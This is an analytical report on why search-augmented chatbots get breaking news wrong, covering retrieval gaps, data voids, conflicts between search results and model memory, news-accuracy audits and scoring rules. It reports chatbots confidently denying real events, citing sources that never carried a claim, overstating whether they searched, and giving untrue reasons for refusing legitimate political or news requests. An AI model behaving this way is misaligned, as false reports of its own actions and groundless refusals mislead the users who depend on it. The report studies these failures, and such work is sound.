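A search can fail at several points. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure for locating the failure. The researchers first check whether the pages a model retrieved contain the evidence it needed. If they don't, a second model judges whether the search queries or the search engine was at fault. The researchers then rerun the original model with only the right pages, and again with those pages mixed in among the others. If the model succeeds the first time but fails the second, the other pages distracted it.

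Hu and colleagues applied this to 144 hard questions about facts that change over days or weeks. Search raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, the best model overall, from 48.6% to 70.1%. Most of the two leading models' remaining failures came after retrieval, usually because conflicting pages misled them. In contrast, Suzgun and colleagues found that bad or empty searches caused most errors on same-day news. Much of this difference comes from the questions. Suzgun's could usually be answered from one article, so the main difficulty was finding it, while Hu's often required a model to combine several pages and discard others. A simple question about something that happened this morning is more like Suzgun's.

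A search engine answers from an index, a stored copy of pages its crawlers have visited, so it misses reports published since the last visit. This delay can be short for major news. The explosions in Caracas began at about 1 am Eastern time, and Claude and Gemini answered correctly less than eight hours later. Crawlers may take much longer to reach a local story.

Publishers can also bar AI companies' crawlers, which leaves gaps in a search index that waiting won't fill. Amani and colleagues found that some sites were missing from particular assistants' results. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sources for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's results. The Chinese platform Xiaohongshu was prominent in DeepSeek's results and absent from the other three assistants'. The researchers did not establish why, and blocked crawlers, licensing deals or the search engine's own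 ranking could each produce this pattern. Two assistants can therefore search for the same event at the same time and find different things. Claude's search, for example, could miss early eyewitness video, which tends to appear first on sites like Reddit and YouTube.

A crawler may retrieve only the headline and opening lines of a paywalled article. These are often enough to confirm that an event occurred, but not to answer questions about how or why it happened.

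Search engines may also rank old pages above new ones. On the morning of the raid, the web had many years' worth of pages describing Maduro as president and only a few hours' worth describing his capture. An assistant reads only a small part of the web. Amani and colleagues counted an average of 43 results per prompt for ChatGPT, 17 for Claude and 14 for DeepSeek. If older pages fill those results, the assistant will get the president wrong even though it searched and read credible sources.

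The model also writes the search query, which can carry its mistake into the search. Hu and colleagues give the example of a query with the wrong date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* contains a real case. In February 2026, its author asked Gemini 3 for the most surprising events of the year so far. In its reasoning, the model interpreted this as a request for a forecast, and it searched for scheduled events, which are among the least surprising. Further searching doesn't necessarily correct such an error. Amani and colleagues found that assistants add more specific dates, places and names with each round of queries, so a model that starts from a wrong date may narrow its search around that date.

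### Data voids

Sometimes a search works but there is nothing good to find. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for search queries that turn up few or no results. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) examines how people exploit them. Search engines are built on the assumption that some relevant content exists for any query. When there is hardly any, the engine still returns its best match, which is likely to be poor or misleading (Golebiewski, quoted in Širovnik, 2024).

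Most voids do no harm because nobody is searching there. Breaking news changes that within minutes, as many people start searching for the same unfamiliar name. *Data voids* describes manipulators who rush to supply conspiratorial content before journalists have published anything. Zelly Martin, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Širovnik that the idea also applies to chatbots, because they also depend on the data available to them. Chatbots arguably make the problem worse, because they can turn thin, odd sources into a fluent paragraph, while a page of search results at least shows readers what the sources are like.

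A well-reported story can also contain a void. By the morning of 3 January the White House had confirmed Maduro's capture, so a search for the event would have found solid reports. But officials had released no picture of him in custody when the fakes that EBU examined began to spread. That left a void for anyone searching for a photograph, and AI-generated images filled it. PolitiFact traced one of them to an X user who said he had made it with AI. It showed soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro, but the agents in the authentic pictures did not wear fatigues. Other clips purported to show Venezuelans celebrating, with inaccurate flags and objects that vanished partway through. An assistant that had correctly found the capture could still have gone wrong when asked what it looked like.

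### When search results contradict memory

A successful search can give the model text that contradicts what it learned in training. Experiments on which one models follow have produced very different results, some of which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares. In a 2021 experiment that only swapped one name for another in a passage, models answered from memory 47% of the time. In a 2023 experiment with fluent, coherent passages, they followed the text 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Quantity also matters, since models given 50 to 100 passages fell back on memory in under 4% of cases.

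*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested what models do when an event is too recent for them to remember. For each of 3,629 questions about dated events, a language model wrote one passage supporting the right answer, one supporting a false answer and one that left the question open. About half of the events came after the cutoffs of the six models tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With no memory of these later events, the models mostly believed the passage they were given. They adopted the false answer 72% to 94% of the time when the passage supported it, and answered correctly 72% to 87% of the time when given the true passage.

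Memory helped protect models somewhat against adopting the false answer on events from before the cutoffs. GPT-5.1 adopted it in 43% of cases and o4-mini in 34%, but the other three models tested on these events did so about 80% of the time.

A question about Maduro doesn't fit neatly into either group. He was captured after every model's cutoff, but the models had already learned an answer to who governed Venezuela, and that answer was wrong by the afternoon of 3 January. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a summary of a keynote lecture, suggests that models may resist correction on such a question. In the experiments it reports, supplied text was least persuasive on facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, and whether a fact changes over time predicted models' resistance better than its popularity did.

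Prompting a model to check its sources can make it adopt fewer false answers, but it can also make the problem worse. Lai and Huang tested a prompt that told models to assess a passage's reliability and then either answer from it or decline. On recent events, Claude 3.7's adoption of false answers fell from 72% to 61%, almost entirely because it became more likely to decline, whether the passage was true or false. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 72% to 56%. On older events, GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers rose from 43% to 75%, because the prompt also told the model to put the passage first. A different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and told the model to put its own knowledge first, recovered most of the correct answers lost in this way, but it can't help with events the model never learned about.

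Genuine documents can mislead a model just as badly when they are out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. When a model answered a question correctly by itself, they showed it one authentic document from before the change. Without being told to trust the document, Llama dropped its correct answer in 30% of cases and Qwen in 37%. In a stress test on medical questions, the much stronger GPT-5.5 dropped 74 of 83 correct answers.

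The follow-up experiment is the most useful one for news. Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, so that the guidance was still in force in one version and superseded in the other. They measured the difference

G = R(in force) − R(superseded)

where R is the share of cases in which the model gave the document's answer. A model that handles dates perfectly would score 1. When the prompt contained only dates, G was small. When it also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Models can evidently use an expiry date, but ordinary news articles don't carry one. Nobody went back to the profiles of President Maduro on 3 January to note that they had ceased to apply.

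Models seem to rely heavily on a text's source. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates between correct and misleading documents, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the source domains lowered it by 23.6 points. Careful human readers also judge a report by its publisher, so this isn't necessarily a fault. This reliance might help explain why Gemini 3 accepted the year from Google Search after rejecting Karpathy's evidence. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, that evidence included genuine Wikipedia entries, but the model called them AI-generated and listed the "dead giveaways".

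In late 2025, a user complained on Brave's community forum that Leo, the AI assistant built into the Brave web browser, denied the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk, who had been shot dead that September. Leo lets users choose among models from several companies, and this user was running a Claude Sonnet model. Staff replied in the thread, *Inaccurate information presented by Brave Leo AI*, that the problem kept recurring with some models and that they had reproduced it in the official Claude and Qwen chatbots. They understood why the models were out of date, since Sonnet's cutoff was July 2025, but couldn't explain why the models were "100% adamant" that the news was a factual error. They were releasing a small change to the system prompt, which they expected to help but not solve the problem.

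This report comes from a product team and doesn't count failures or record whether a search had run in each case. It does show that people who build on these models found their certainty stranger than their ignorance. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* gives an example of how such certainty can affect a model's treatment of search results. When asked about an episode of Kirk's show that the vice president had hosted after Kirk's death, Gemini 3 found the reports and reasoned that they were "almost certainly simulated". It then decided to answer from them anyway. One reader of the post wondered whether this suspicion is a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. This guess is plausible, since such attacks often work by telling the model something strange about its situation.

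### What the assistant can truthfully report

Each of these failures leaves the assistant with something true to say, and with something that it can't conclude.

| What happened | What the assistant can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No search ran | "I did not search, and this may be later than my training data." | Whether the event happened |
| The search returned nothing relevant | "I searched at 8:50 am Eastern time and found no reports." | Whether reports exist that the search missed |
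| The search returned only old pages | "The newest page I found is from December." | Whether anything has changed since |
| A paywall hid the main report | "I could read only the headline and first lines." | The details |
| The search found a data void | "I found posts claiming this, but no news or official report." | Whether the posts are right |
| The sources disagree | "I found reports that conflict", followed by who reports what | Which of them is right |

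An assistant should say when it searched, because the result soon goes out of date. A user who reads "I found no reports" at noon needs to know whether the assistant searched at noon or at dawn.

Sentences like "I searched" are true only if they match what the software did, and a model can write them whether or not it has searched. Perplexity's claim that no credible reporting supported Wired's question sounds like the result of a search. If the system ran a weak search or none for the flagged question, the reply greatly overstated what it had done.

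Outsiders have trouble checking whether an assistant searched. Pathirage and Srijomkwan tried to detect Gemini's searches from the data that Google's software returned, but their indicator was positive for all 400 questions, so it could not show which ones had triggered a search. Citations are also an imperfect guide. In the replies that Amani and colleagues examined from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims had support in pages that the assistant had retrieved but never cited. The reliable way to fill in the table's middle column is for the software to give the model a record of whether a search ran, when it ran, and what it returned.

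### How much "I found nothing" proves

An empty search is evidence against an event, and the evidence is stronger when the search was more likely to find a report if the event had happened. As with gaps in a model's memory, an empty search multiplies the odds that the event happened by 1 − s, where s is the probability that a search would find a reliable report of a real event.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an event has happened. In the first hour after such an event, reporters may still be confirming it and crawlers may not have visited their pages, so s, the probability that a search would find a report of it, might be 0.2. An empty search then lowers the probability that the event happened only from 50% to 44%. After a week, s for a major event might be 0.98, and the same empty result lowers the probability from 50% to about 2%. These values are illustrative, but s rises over time,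 so "I found nothing" is a weak reason for doubt in the first hour and a strong one a week later.

If no search ran, s is zero and the odds stay where they were. ChatGPT had not run a search on the morning of 3 January. If it had run a competent search at 9 am and found nothing, it would have had fair reason to doubt that US forces had seized a head of state, because news organisations were covering the story by then.

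A second empty search multiplies the odds by (1 − s) again only if it fails independently of the first. A query with the same wrong date, sent to the same index, will probably fail for the same reason, so a different query or search engine is a better test. Bigger events are also easier to find. The capture of a president will be widely reported within hours, but a factory fire in a small town, reported only by a local paper that blocks AI crawlers, may be as hard to find after a week as it was in the first hour.

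## Wrong answers and declined answers about recent news

An assistant whose search turns up little can either answer and risk being wrong, or decline and leave the user without an answer. In 2024, chatbots often declined questions about the news. A year later they almost never did, and whether that was an improvement depends on how one counts wrong and declined answers.

### How refusals disappeared

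NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has audited the leading chatbots repeatedly since 2024. Each audit uses ten false claims circulating online. Testers put each claim to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). A reply can repeat the claim, correct it or do neither, which NewsGuard calls a non-response.

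NewsGuard (2025) compared August 2025 with August 2024. Of the other figures below, those for June 2025 come from Talbot and Olson (2025) in *AI False Claims Monitor*, those for July 2025 from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and those for January 2026 from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Corrected the claim |
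|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | Over 28% | Not published | Not published |

Chatbots stopped giving non-responses as they gained live web search. Before that, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), they often cited the date their data ended or declined to comment on sensitive topics. The non-responses of 2024 therefore included some truthful statements about a knowledge cutoff.

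Over the year to August 2025, non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 and corrections by 14. If the chatbots handled all other prompts as before, they got slightly more than half of the newly answered ones wrong. NewsGuard's headline reported that false answers had nearly doubled, but its broader "fail rate", which adds non-responses to false answers, fell from 49% to 35%.

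The doubling is also less certain than it sounds, because each audit has only ten claims and a single hard one can move the result a lot. In June 2025, six of the 11 chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated the false claim that flight-tracking data showed Chinese planes carrying military aid to Iran. Britain's Telegraph and Australia's News.com.au had both run the story, so a search would have turned up apparently good sources. A reply that attributed the claim to those outlets would have been true. The choice of month also matters when results can swing as much as they did between July and August 2025. A comparison made in July would have found 20% false answers, against 18% the summer before.

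The BBC's figures, by contrast, show improved accuracy on ordinary news questions. Its journalists rated 362 replies from December 2024 and 237 from May and June 2025, from the same four chatbots. Refusals fell from 13 to one, and the share of replies with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough, because the BBC used paid versions of some chatbots in the first round and free ones in the second. The two sets of results are still compatible, because search helps when most of what it finds is accurate, as with the questions BBC audiences ask, but does harm when a falsehood has spread faster than its correction.

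### Outdated answers and other errors

The BBC's second round was part of a much larger study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For that study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audience searches. Journalists rated 2,709 replies for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and added opinion.

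At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the replies. The most common problems were with sourcing, such as missing links and citations that don't support the claim. These affected 31% of replies, so the 45% figure is not a rate of factual errors, though it is often quoted as an error rate. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of replies, with little difference between the four chatbots. The share of replies with any significant problem ranged from 30% for Perplexity to 76% for Gemini, mostly because of Gemini's citations. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few users would make this request, and it may have made good sourcing harder.

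The study left refusals out of the ratings, so a chatbot could have raised its score by declining hard questions, but the chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, too few to matter. In one refusal, Copilot told Norway's public broadcaster that a widely reported criminal case against a doctor seemed to be "off-limits". The journalists suspected that the topic of abuse had triggered a safety rule.

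The EBU and BBC describe outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems but do not count it separately. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that Francis was pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's reply also gave the date of Francis's death. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 vote instead of the one held a month before the question.

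In the same study, Gemini denied the premise of a question, much as ChatGPT did with Maduro. Two NASA astronauts had spent over nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. When a Finnish broadcaster asked why they had been stuck, Gemini said that they had not been, and added, "You might be confusing this with a sci-fi movie". It gave a Portuguese broadcaster much the same answer. The astronauts' stay had begun a year earlier, so the story was no longer breaking news.

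*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, separates outdated answers from other errors. On general questions in English about the 2026 US elections, 6% of replies were outdated, 6% were inaccurate for other reasons, and 16% were incomplete or unclear. Old information therefore accounted for about half of the replies that could seriously have misled a voter. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

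In a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of the October 2026 answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, the US public radio network NPR reported (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Voting rules change between elections and differ between states, so a chatbot can find an official page and still give the previous election's deadline.

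Recent events seem to be harder for chatbots than settled subjects. The evaluation company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions in a study that Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) summarises. According to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, the chatbots made factual errors on 44% of breaking-news prompts and 26% of "evergreen" ones, whose answers change slowly. Similarly, in the EBU and BBC ratings, journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of replies about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which had risen for weeks, and in 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

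Forum AI's study also shows how much a failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed when the researchers also assessed bias and choice of sources. Suzgun and colleagues counted only wrong facts and found much lower error rates, 3% to 11%. These results are consistent, since a reply can give the right fact and still cite a poor source or leave out context.

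### Denials of Charlie Kirk's death

A chatbot with access to live posts can still deny that an event happened. In September 2025, the Grok and Perplexity accounts that publicly answer users on the social network X both denied that Charlie Kirk had been killed.

A gunman shot Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah on Wednesday 10 September, and videos of the shooting soon spread across X. When a user asked Grok whether Kirk could have survived, it replied that he "survives this one easily". Other users objected, but Grok insisted that the video was "a meme edit" with effects added for comedy, and that Kirk was "fine and active as ever". A later reply, described in Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*, acknowledged that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, but still treated it as satire. By Thursday morning Grok accepted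 that Kirk was dead, but still mentioned an unrelated "meme video". That day Perplexity's account told a user that a post contained misinformation because Kirk was "still alive", according to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025).

A data void might explain Grok's first replies but not the later one, which itself included the confirmation. Grok had the evidence and misclassified it, much as Gemini 3 did months later when it mistook real news for satire. X is full of jokes and edited clips, which may have made Grok more likely to make this mistake, but neither company has explained the errors. X and Perplexity did not answer NewsGuard's questions.

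During the same days, Grok also made the opposite mistake. Users on X had wrongly named Michael Mallinson as the gunman, and Grok confirmed the rumour, citing "verified reports" from CNN, The New York Times and Fox News, none of which had reported it. Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, had been in Toronto at the time of the shooting.

*False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, an AFP report in The Star, connects the episode with NewsGuard's finding that chatbots had stopped refusing questions. The connection is plausible, since a chatbot that declined to comment on an unfolding shooting would have made neither mistake. But we know about these replies because users and reporters noticed them, so we can't use them to estimate how often the two accounts were wrong. Google, whose search summary had repeated a false claim about Kirk and a Ukrainian blacklist, told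 NewsGuard that the "vast majority" of searches on the subject returned accurate answers.

### Tests made only of false claims

NewsGuard's regular audits would not have revealed these denials of Kirk's death, because every claim the audits test is false and the correct reply is always to say so. A chatbot that denied every surprising event would get a perfect score, but it would also have wrongly told users that Maduro was still president and Kirk was alive.

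The same limitation applies to a joint test by NPR and NewsGuard, in which chatbots achieved some of their best results so far. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and looked at the first page of results from four search engines. All six chatbots rejected the premise of a leading question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

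On average, the chatbots fully corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely than the search engines to fail completely, even though a results page passed if it had just one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood uncritically. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than either. Google's summaries corrected the false story most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

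Replies that mixed truth and falsehood counted as failures in the three-quarters figure. Google objected that many of the replies marked as failures gave useful context and links. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph of its reply that it had found no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none but does little good beneath several paragraphs of disinformation.

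An audit could measure both kinds of mistake by mixing false claims with true ones that sound equally unlikely. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has found both. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing their findings. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Many were false acceptances, such as accepting an AI-generated picture of a broken aeroplane window as real, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so we can't calculate an error rate.

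The reporters asked again after publishing, which tests whether the earlier errors came from a missing source. Every model that had been wrong about the aeroplane window now got it right. Grok and one Gemini model corrected themselves about a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission, but two other Gemini models did not. Grok also withdrew an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, but then said that he was not the mayor of New York. This answer was probably outdated, because he had taken office only that January.

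### What the testers actually tested

Full Fact accessed the models through their developer interfaces, which software companies use to build products. OpenAI replied that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience, and Google said that the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI's objection is serious, especially for questions about recent events, because a developer interface can leave out the consumer app's system prompt, and search may work differently or be switched off.

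The interface matters more in some tests than in others, though, and testers can check how much. McQue reports that when Anthropic raised the same point about the voting test, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, the nonprofit answered that it had got comparable results on Claude's website. Google says that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the false claims when the company retried them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, and by then the fact-checks were online for Gemini to find. The retest therefore shows what users get now, but it is weak evidence of what they would have got on the day.

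Publishing an audit can also change the product. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, giving no answer instead of a wrong one. Google said it had also updated some of its responses. Anyone who reruns the same questions will therefore tend to overestimate how much the product has improved on new ones.

Older audits are out of date. The EBU and BBC study tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced several times. Its examples still show what can go wrong, but its percentages are a poor guide to a chatbot in December 2026.

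### How a scoring rule changes the ranking

Suppose two assistants each receive 100 questions about today's news. Assistant A answers all of them and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Assistant B gets 70 right and 5 wrong, and replies "not known yet" to the other 25. For 15 of those 25, no reliable source had established the answer at the time, so B's reply was correct and any definite answer was a mistake.

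| Scoring rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each right answer | 80 | 70 |
| The same, minus one point for each wrong answer | 60 | 65 |
| One point for each right answer, including a correct "not known yet" | 80 | 85 |

A wins under the first rule and B under the other two, although each assistant's answers are the same under all three. More generally, if a wrong answer loses k points and a declined answer scores zero, A scores 80 − 20k and B scores 70 − 5k, so B is ahead whenever k is more than two-thirds.

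Applied to NewsGuard's figures, the same rule gives the chatbots a score of 51 − 18k in August 2024 and 65 − 35k in August 2025. The later chatbots score higher only if k is below about 0.82, meaning that a false answer does less than about four-fifths as much harm as a correct one does good.

In February 2025, the Tow Center tested eight AI search tools on ten articles from each of 20 publishers. Researchers gave each tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search found every article within its first three results, but the tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. ChatGPT never declined and signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies, while Copilot declined more often than it answered.

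TechSpot reports that ChatGPT was completely right on 28% of its 200 queries and completely wrong on 57%, or 56 and 114 queries. Copilot declined 104 times, was completely right on 16 queries and was completely wrong on 66. ChatGPT had more right answers but also more wrong ones. Under the penalty rule, leaving partly right answers aside, Copilot scores higher once k exceeds about 0.83.

Copilot did not choose well which questions to decline, however. If ChatGPT had declined 104 queries at random, it would have given about 27 completely right answers and 55 completely wrong ones, which is more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Copilot gave. Declining is useful when an assistant would otherwise answer wrongly, and a refusal rate alone can't show whether that was the case. The test asked chatbots to trace quotations and ran each query only once, so it is better evidence about guessing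 than about accuracy on breaking news.

Scoring rules matter to developers as well as to readers of league tables. An assistant that gives the right answer with probability p gains from answering, on average, only if

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k)

If k is 0, the assistant should always guess. If k is 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and if k is 3, only when it is more than 75% likely to be. Researchers at OpenAI, whom the EBU and BBC cite, argue that models guess partly because the tests used to train and evaluate them reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as a test with k = 0 does. The researchers suggest changing the tests.

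The right k depends on the question. Someone who asks how to vote can miss their chance if the reply gives a wrong deadline, whereas contacting the election office instead takes a few minutes, so k should be well above 1. For a football score it could be much lower. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published alongside their study lists both refusing legitimate news questions and an over-confident tone as faults, so a developer can't satisfy it by having the assistant refuse every news question or answer every one confidently.

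Penalising wrong answers still gives no credit for a correct "not known yet". NPR first checked whether a reply began with a direct, accurate yes or no, or a direct challenge to a misleading premise. A reply that began "No reliable source has confirmed this yet" would have been muddled at best, and NPR counted muddled replies as failures. That was reasonable for stories that NewsGuard had already disproved. In the first hour of a new story, the same reply might be the most accurate one available, but an auditor can recognise this only with a record of what reliable sources had established by then. A journalist who follows the story can make that judgement. One BBC evaluator, for example, marked Gemini down for not giving "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'".

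## Why a missing answer is taken for suppression

An assistant that declines to answer avoids saying something false, but its user may conclude that somebody is hiding the truth. For example, after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, Meta stopped its assistant from answering questions about the shooting so that it wouldn't get the facts wrong. Later that month, Trump accused Meta of trying to rig the presidential election.

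### Meta AI and the Butler shooting

The gunman opened fire on Saturday 13 July at a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, seems at first to have searched for news of the shooting and found none. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* describes a screenshot that three accounts posted on X. In it, Meta AI said it had "tried to search for the latest information on Donald Trump" but "didn't find anything about an assassination attempt on him today". The reply was fairly good because it mentioned the search and didn't deny the event. One of the accounts called it "all part of Deep state!" and another accused Meta of "shamelessly censoring" the news.

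Meta also programmed the assistant to give a generic reply. A screenshot from 28 July, one of several that Cercone and Swann (2024) examined for PolitiFact, probably shows this reply. Asked about the assassination attempt, Meta AI said it couldn't help and added, "I don't always have access to the most up-to-date information." The user then asked about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign and got a detailed account of its launch on 21 July, eight days after the shooting.

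Another user asked Meta AI why it had plenty of information about Harris's campaign and none about the attempt on Trump's life. It replied that the attempt was "a fictional event", whereas the campaign was "a real and ongoing event", thereby denying the question's premise in a direct comparison of the two candidates.

One post on X alleging a "suppression and cover-up" reached 2.7 million views, according to Širovnik. An unrelated mistake by Meta made matters worse: its software put a fact-check label on a genuine photo of Trump raising his fist after the shooting, because the photo closely resembled a doctored copy in which the Secret Service agents were smiling. On 30 July Trump urged his supporters to "go after Meta and Google".

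Joel Kaplan, Meta's vice-president for global policy, responded the same day in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*. He explained that the first reports of the shooting were very confused and included false claims that it never happened, so Meta had programmed its assistant "to simply not answer questions" about it. He conceded that Meta should have updated the replies sooner. He said the denials, in "a small number of cases", were hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model produces unintentionally. He rejected the charge of bias but said he understood why people had that impression.

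The users who thought Meta had deliberately silenced its assistant were right, but nobody has produced evidence that it did so to help Harris. The false denials don't need a political explanation either, since ChatGPT told a tester at Business Insider that there were no credible reports of the Butler attempt, and OpenAI had no part in Meta's rule. But if the screenshot of 28 July shows the programmed reply, Meta AI gave a technical excuse for a decision that people at Meta had made. Anyone who later read Kaplan's statement had good reason to doubt the next excuse.

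### Google's autocomplete

Google faced the same accusation in the same weeks over autocomplete, the feature that suggests searches as someone types. The conservative X account Libs of TikTok posted a recording in which typing "President Donald" brought up only "President Donald Regan". Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump, also got "president donald duck" and asked whether Google had imposed a "search ban". Others complained that autocomplete suggested nothing about the assassination attempt.

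Cercone and Swann repeated the searches on 29 and 30 July and got similar results. They also scrolled further down than the recordings showed. A box of headlines about Harris appeared near the top of a search for Trump, but most of the results below it were about Trump.

Google said autocomplete's protections against suggestions about political violence were out of date, so they also blocked suggestions about a real attack. It attributed the missing suggestions for Trump's name to a bug that affected other politicians too. Typing "President Ba" offered "President Barbie" instead of Barack Obama, and "vice president K" brought up nothing.

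The bug is a convincing explanation because any user could test it by typing a few letters. The protections are less clear-cut. Google had chosen to block a whole category of suggestions, but did so before the shooting and with no particular candidate in mind. A user who typed the first words of a question about Butler and saw no suggestions could not have known that.

### One Copilot user's suspicion

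On 2 May 2026, four months after the raid on Caracas, Steven Coleman complained on Microsoft's support forum that Copilot was calling the US capture of Maduro fake news (Coleman, 2026, *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*). Coleman had sent it links and screenshots of news reports and a Pentagon page, but Copilot insisted that the sites weren't real. When Coleman pasted in Claude's account of the capture, Copilot called it "fictional or hallucinated content that looks like news".

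Coleman suggested that somebody might have hacked Copilot to stop it from sharing the information. Copilot replied that nobody had hacked it or blocked its access. It had no way of knowing this, and a hacked assistant could have said the same.

This is one user's report, and it doesn't include the full conversation or establish whether Copilot searched. An AI-generated reply on the forum blamed known limitations of AI and ruled out hacking. That is very likely correct, but the reply appeared 16 seconds after Coleman's post, too soon for anyone at Microsoft to have investigated. Coleman's theory did fit what happened, because an assistant that rejects every piece of evidence behaves much like one that somebody has blocked.

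### Silence that somebody chose

Some assistants do withhold political information. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 10,030 prompts that tended to draw censored answers from the company's better-known R1. V3 refused only 48 of them, but replied to another 1,296 with stock text that favoured China and didn't answer the question. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that R1 often named the sensitive subject in its reasoning and then left it out of the answer. Most of this censorship looks like an ordinary answer, so a user who watches for refusals would miss it.

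The question is harder for companies that don't operate under a censorship regime. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In March 2026, the Board's researchers gave ten models from six companies the same requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The researchers repeated every request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia, where such criticism is legal.

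The models refused requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick 34% of the time for the restrictive countries and 14% for the others. The gap varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of these requests for the restrictive countries and 16% for the others, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and none, and Grok 4 Fast refused none for either group. The models refused requests for an opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, 41% of the time for both groups.

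The models' explanations were often untrue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Its stated reason was that it made no such flyers about any political figure, "regardless of country", but it made one against Trump and one against King Charles III every time the researchers asked. Gemini 3 Pro, declining to criticise the King of Thailand, cited Thai laws against insulting the monarchy, which don't apply in Australia. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reason is only a clue to its behaviour, and that users may take it as fact.

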